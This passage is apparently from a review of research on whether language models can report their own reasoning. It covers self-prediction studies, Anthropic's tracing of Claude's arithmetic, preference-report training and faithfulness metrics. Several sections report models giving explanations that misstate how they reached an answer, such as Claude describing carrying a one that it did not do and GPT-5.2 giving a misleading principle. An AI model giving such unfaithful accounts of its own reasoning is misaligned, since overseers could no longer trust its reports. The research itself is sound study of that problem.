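The studies also asked models to predict different things. Self-simulation could help a model predict the first few characters of a reply, but it is little help in predicting how often the model lies. Blandfort and Pawar could therefore be right about general tendencies even if Binder and colleagues are right about single answers. This doesn't explain the conflict with Song and colleagues, whose second experiment also concerned a single word. In that experiment, the question included the two candidate words, so a model could judge them by general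 knowledge without working out what it would write.

The choice of outsider also affects the result. Claude Sonnet 4 had a record of the target's behaviour, and GPT-4o had thousands of examples of Llama's answers. The outsiders in Introspect-Bench had no such evidence, so they are the easiest to beat. The OLMo siblings had no examples either, but they resembled the target so closely that examples would have added little.

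The dispute is partly about what should count as privileged access. If Llama predicts itself by running its own computation, an exact copy of Llama could predict it equally well. Song and colleagues would want evidence of more than similarity before calling this introspection. Binder and colleagues would count it, because their outsider is a different model that has only the training data. Their standard may be enough for someone who wants to question a model about its behaviour, since people can't run a model's computation in their heads. But they could run the model on the prompt, which Binder and colleagues acknowledge would be simpler for all the tasks on which their method worked.

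Fine-tuning two OLMo siblings would combine the strengths of both designs. A researcher could train siblings A and B on the same examples to predict A's answers, then score them only on new prompts that A and B answer differently. B would have almost the same ability and background as A, but if it predicted A's answers by simulating its own, it would be wrong on every one of those prompts. If A still predicted its own answers better than B predicted them, differences in training data or general ability would be unlikely to explain the gap. The researcher should also repeat the test with the roles reversed, in case A's answers were easier to predict.

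## Do the stated reasons match the computation?

A model could predict its own output better than any outsider and still give a false reason for it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will answer "95" to "36 + 59", then says it got there by carrying the one. Any correct way of adding produces 95, so we can't tell from the answer whether the model carried a one.

An experimenter can check a stated reason by changing the input it names. For example, replacing "keys" with "key" tests whether the plural noun affected the verb. This requires no access to the network's internals, but it can't distinguish between methods that respond to every change in the same way. Changing 36 + 59 to 36 + 58 lowers the answer to 94 whether the model carries a one, counts upwards or looks up the sum in a memorised table.

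The alternative is to trace the computation by looking for intermediate results in the activations, then altering them to see whether the output changes as expected. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with the company's Claude models. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found a representation of Texas before the model produced "Austin". When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model produced "Sacramento". If Claude had explained that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, it would have named a step it used.

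### How Claude added 36 and 59

The Anthropic researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing any steps. One path estimated the size of the sum while another, working in parallel, calculated its last digit exactly. In one problem, the numbers ended in 6 and 9, so the second path gave a last digit of 5. If the first path estimated a sum from 88 to 97 (an illustrative range), the answer had to be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5.

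When asked how it had reached 95, however, Claude described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5, carrying the 1, and adding it to 3 and 5 to get 9. This partly matches the traced computation, which also combined the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. But the tens digit came from the estimate, not from carrying the 1.

The researchers suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but have to learn to do the arithmetic "in their heads" without such a guide. Claude had no special training in reporting its computation, and it gave its explanation after the answer, which was a single number.

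This is some of the most direct evidence that a stated reason can be wrong, but it covers only one kind of sum. The researchers say that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of their tools. Claude could have carried a one in the part they missed. The question was also ambiguous, because people who ask how someone did a sum often want a method they can follow, and the school method is a good answer to that.

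Tracing can also confirm a stated step. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written working matched the traced computation, which included a step for the square root of 64. When another problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation.

In 2025, people needed a few hours to understand the trace of a model's computation on a prompt of a few dozen words. Most researchers therefore change the input instead, or train a model to use a rule they have chosen.

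### Rules that models used but couldn't state

In an experiment described on an AI-safety forum in 2026, researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, on tasks without ever stating the rules. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

One task required the model to subtract without being told to. The prompt contained two tables, one linking Greek letters to numbers and the other linking numbers to colours. For example (with invented entries), if alpha is 17, delta is 5 and 12 is green, the correct answer to "alpha, delta" is "green", because 17 − 5 = 12. The model had to learn the subtraction from examples, and it couldn't memorise the answers because the tables changed every time. As with a repeated string of random tokens, the researchers knew in advance of a cause that a good explanation had to include, in this case the subtraction.

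The other tasks were sorting lists of four to eight numbers in increasing order, solving chess puzzles and playing an invented game called Hot Square Capture. In this game, each player has one piece on a four-by-four board and can capture the other player's piece only when moving from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern.

After training, the researchers asked the models to explain particular answers and to state the rules. Both models had improved at every task, but their explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture had not improved. One model claimed that a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was hot, which is not a rule of the game. The researchers concluded that models trained this way generally can't put their reasoning into words.

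The models did better at explaining sorting, although they sometimes gave a wrong rule, such as ordering the numbers by length and then alphabetically. But a model asked to explain a sorted list can infer the rule from the list, and "increasing order" is also an obvious guess. The researchers noticed the same problem in a version of the table task that used addition instead of subtraction. The model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training.

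The failures are hard to interpret for two reasons. Chess training damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, and by the end they tended to answer questions with moves. In Hot Square Capture, the researchers computed the best move for only 480 positions, and 86% of those are draws with perfect play. A model might learn good moves for many of them without learning the capture rule, and would then have no rule to report, a problem the table task doesn't have.

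In another version of Hot Square Capture, the researchers let the models reason in words before each move and rewarded good moves. Both learned to play, but neither could state the correct rules, and gpt-oss-20b kept denying that it knew them.

A reader of the study suggested that how well a model reports a behaviour depends on whether it learned the behaviour as a trait of the character it plays or only as a pattern. People who choose risky bets often describe themselves as risk-takers, so training a model to choose risky bets may also change how it describes itself. Subtracting numbers in a table isn't typical of any kind of person, so training a model to do it may not affect its self-description. If this is right, models should be better at reporting preferences than arbitrary rules.

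### Preferences learned from examples

Models can report some preferences that they have learned only from examples. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats or Thor choosing between refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers gave each character a random weight $\omega_i$ from −100 to 100 for each attribute. The character chose whichever option $o$ had the higher score:

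$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the value of attribute $i$ on a common scale. Suppose there are only two attributes, and Macbeth's weights are 80 for quiet surroundings and −40 for ceiling height. A flat with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 40 − 36 = 4. A noisier flat with much lower ceilings has values of 0.3 and 0.1 and scores 24 − 4 = 20, so he chooses the second flat.

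The models learned from 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then collected 50 new choices per character and used them to estimate the weights the models had learned. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In fresh contexts, they gave the models further decisions and asked them to report the weights they were using instead of choosing. These are the correlations between the reported weights and the weights estimated from the choices:

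| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the figures in the middle row, because the weights were random. A character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the original models' reports were almost useless. For the bottom row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

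The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had specified, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is less clear because common sense could shape both the choices and the reports for a familiar character, and some of the improvement may come from practice with the answer scale.

The decisions were about as simple as possible, with a single letter, "A" or "B", for each choice. Even so, a weight describes only how strongly an attribute affects the choice. A model could report all five weights correctly and still be wrong about how it combined them, as Claude was about how it combined two numbers.

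Plunkett and colleagues also say that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose like Macbeth might also have trained it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, without the model examining its own computation. A useful control, like the one Binder and colleagues used, would be to train a different model on GPT-4o's choices and ask that model for the weights.

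### Training a model to explain its own activations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* includes that control. It describes training a copy of a model, called an explainer, to answer questions about the unchanged original. The correct answers came from experiments on the original. The paper compares this explainer with explainers made from other models.

In one task, the explainer receives a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and has to describe the text that activates it, such as names of cities. To score a description, another model uses it to predict how active the direction will be at each token in a set of texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, multiplied by 100. These are the results for activations taken from ordinary web text:

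| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model being explained | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its instruction-tuned version | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 21.1 |

An explainer's size helped less than its similarity to the model being explained. However, the model did not explain itself significantly better than its predecessor did. The result therefore shows that similar models can read each other's activations, which is how Song and colleagues explained apparent self-knowledge. The larger Llama also had to convert the smaller one's activations into its own format, and it scored only 12.6 until the researchers trained that conversion separately. Much of the gap between explainers may therefore come from the difficulty of the conversion.

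In another task, the model has to predict how its next output would change if someone altered its activations. The researchers run "Paris is the capital of", swap in some activations from "Rome is the capital of", and record the model's most likely output. Qwen3-8B's predictions exactly matched its own output 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% when a Llama-3.1-8B explainer with the same training predicted Qwen's output. Llama's predictions matched its own output 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% when Qwen predicted Llama's output.

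But the models hardly needed the altered activations. Without access to them, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2%, both higher than the other model's score with access. Most of the advantage may therefore have come from being better at working out what the original model would say.

The task closest to explaining a single token uses exam questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. Given the question and the hint, the explainer has to predict whether the model's most likely next token would change if the hint were removed, and what the new one would be. These are the percentages of cases in which it got both parts right:

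| Explainer | Explaining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Explaining Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 62.7% |

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Qwen and Llama were each better at explaining themselves than at explaining the other, which the paper counts as privileged access. But Qwen also explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. The usual test compares two predictors of the same model, and by that test only Qwen had an advantage in explaining itself.

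The paper attributes this to Llama's general weakness at the task, and Llama did score lower after training than the 21.0% it scored before. The two self-explanation scores add up to more than the other two (80.9 against 47.7), as in the results from Binder and colleagues. But most of that difference comes from Qwen's high score on itself, and the comparison covers only two models.

Training clearly changed what Qwen reported. Before training, Qwen said that removing the hint would change its answer in only 0.4% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half. A model's failure to acknowledge an influence when first asked is therefore weak evidence that it can't learn to report it.

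### Explanations without special training

Most people who ask a chatbot for its reasons haven't trained it to report them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered binary questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. They gave each answer and its explanation together, in random order.

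Another model then saw the question, the first model's answer and a similar case, and predicted how the first model would answer the similar case. It predicted this once with the explanation and once without. The researchers chose the similar cases from real data, unlike in the tests where a model proposes its own edit. Each case differed from the original in at most two features.

If $a_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $a_e$ its accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

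$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_e - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes 10 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 33%. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five observers and found gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas about runaway cars to 42.8% on diabetes.

Some explanations made the observers' predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

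Sampling limits this score too. Even an observer that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8%. The gain from the model's explanations was 35.6%, so they could have been much more informative.

A plausible explanation might help an observer whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

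| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was consistently more useful than another model's, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the other model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. As in Introspect-Bench, the other models had no training on the target's behaviour, so the remaining difference could come from habits of the target that another model could learn from examples.

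The random order of the reason and the answer also matters, because a reason written first can influence the answer. Separate results for the two orders would show how much of the gain comes from the model reporting what caused its answer, rather than from the stated reason influencing that answer.

Reasons written before an answer can also leave out whatever decided it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models factual questions and documents containing false answers. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. The reasoning for the two answers had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when a model gave the same answer both times. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same facts about a Japanese astronomer both times, but partly accepted the document's claim that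 he was a politician in one answer and rejected it in the other.

This evidence is weak because reasoning about one person should mention the same facts whichever answer follows. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts, and a stated reason for using one source over the other would most likely appear in those phrases.

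### Explaining longer answers

In practice, questions about a model's behaviour are often about something odd in a long reply. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator to find such cases in real conversations and look for their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names seem to have caused it.

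Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the reply. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. They asked each question in the same conversation, after the model's reply, and trained two Qwen models to answer them.

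Both models then did better on new cases and on a different kind of test, in which a user's opinion or another hint might have influenced the answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said "yes" when asked whether removing the user's opinion would change its verdict on a personal dispute. After training, it said "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't.

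This improvement doesn't require special access to the model's own computation. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with questions about Llama's. In both cases, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the conversations without this training, was about as accurate.

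The result conflicts with the advantage that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports for the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile and note that Binder and colleagues found no advantage when models predicted whether a hint would influence their answers. They also suggest that more varied questions may need more training data, because the models first have to learn how the target generally behaves.

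The length of the answer may be another reason. Self-simulation could help a model predict how a hint affects its next token, but not how often a mistake would appear in 30 long replies. The outsider could also read the original reply, which removes some of the uncertainty that self-knowledge might otherwise reduce.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's activations, but none helped it predict the effects of the edits. One tool writes its descriptions in ordinary language, and they checked these in 479 cases where the edit had changed the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated the causal link between them in only three cases. The tools could only read activations, whereas the Anthropic researchers had replaced the idea of Texas and watched the answer change, so they could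 be more confident that Claude used it.

Asking the models for reasons in their own words worked less well than asking yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two Qwen models on the investigator's full reports, which listed the causes it had found and the experiments that supported them. They then asked why the models had given answers that agreed with a hint. The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, improved from 59% to 68% accuracy at mentioning the hint only when it had mattered. Qwen3-8B learned to cite the hint whether or not it had mattered. When the hint was a user's opinion, the model cited it in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

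In the new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weaker observers predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help, unlike those in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The difference may come from the questions. A heart-disease question describes a patient with nine features, so even a rough explanation can point to the right ones. Explaining the random-number mistake would require Gemma to pick out two parameter names from a 50-line script.
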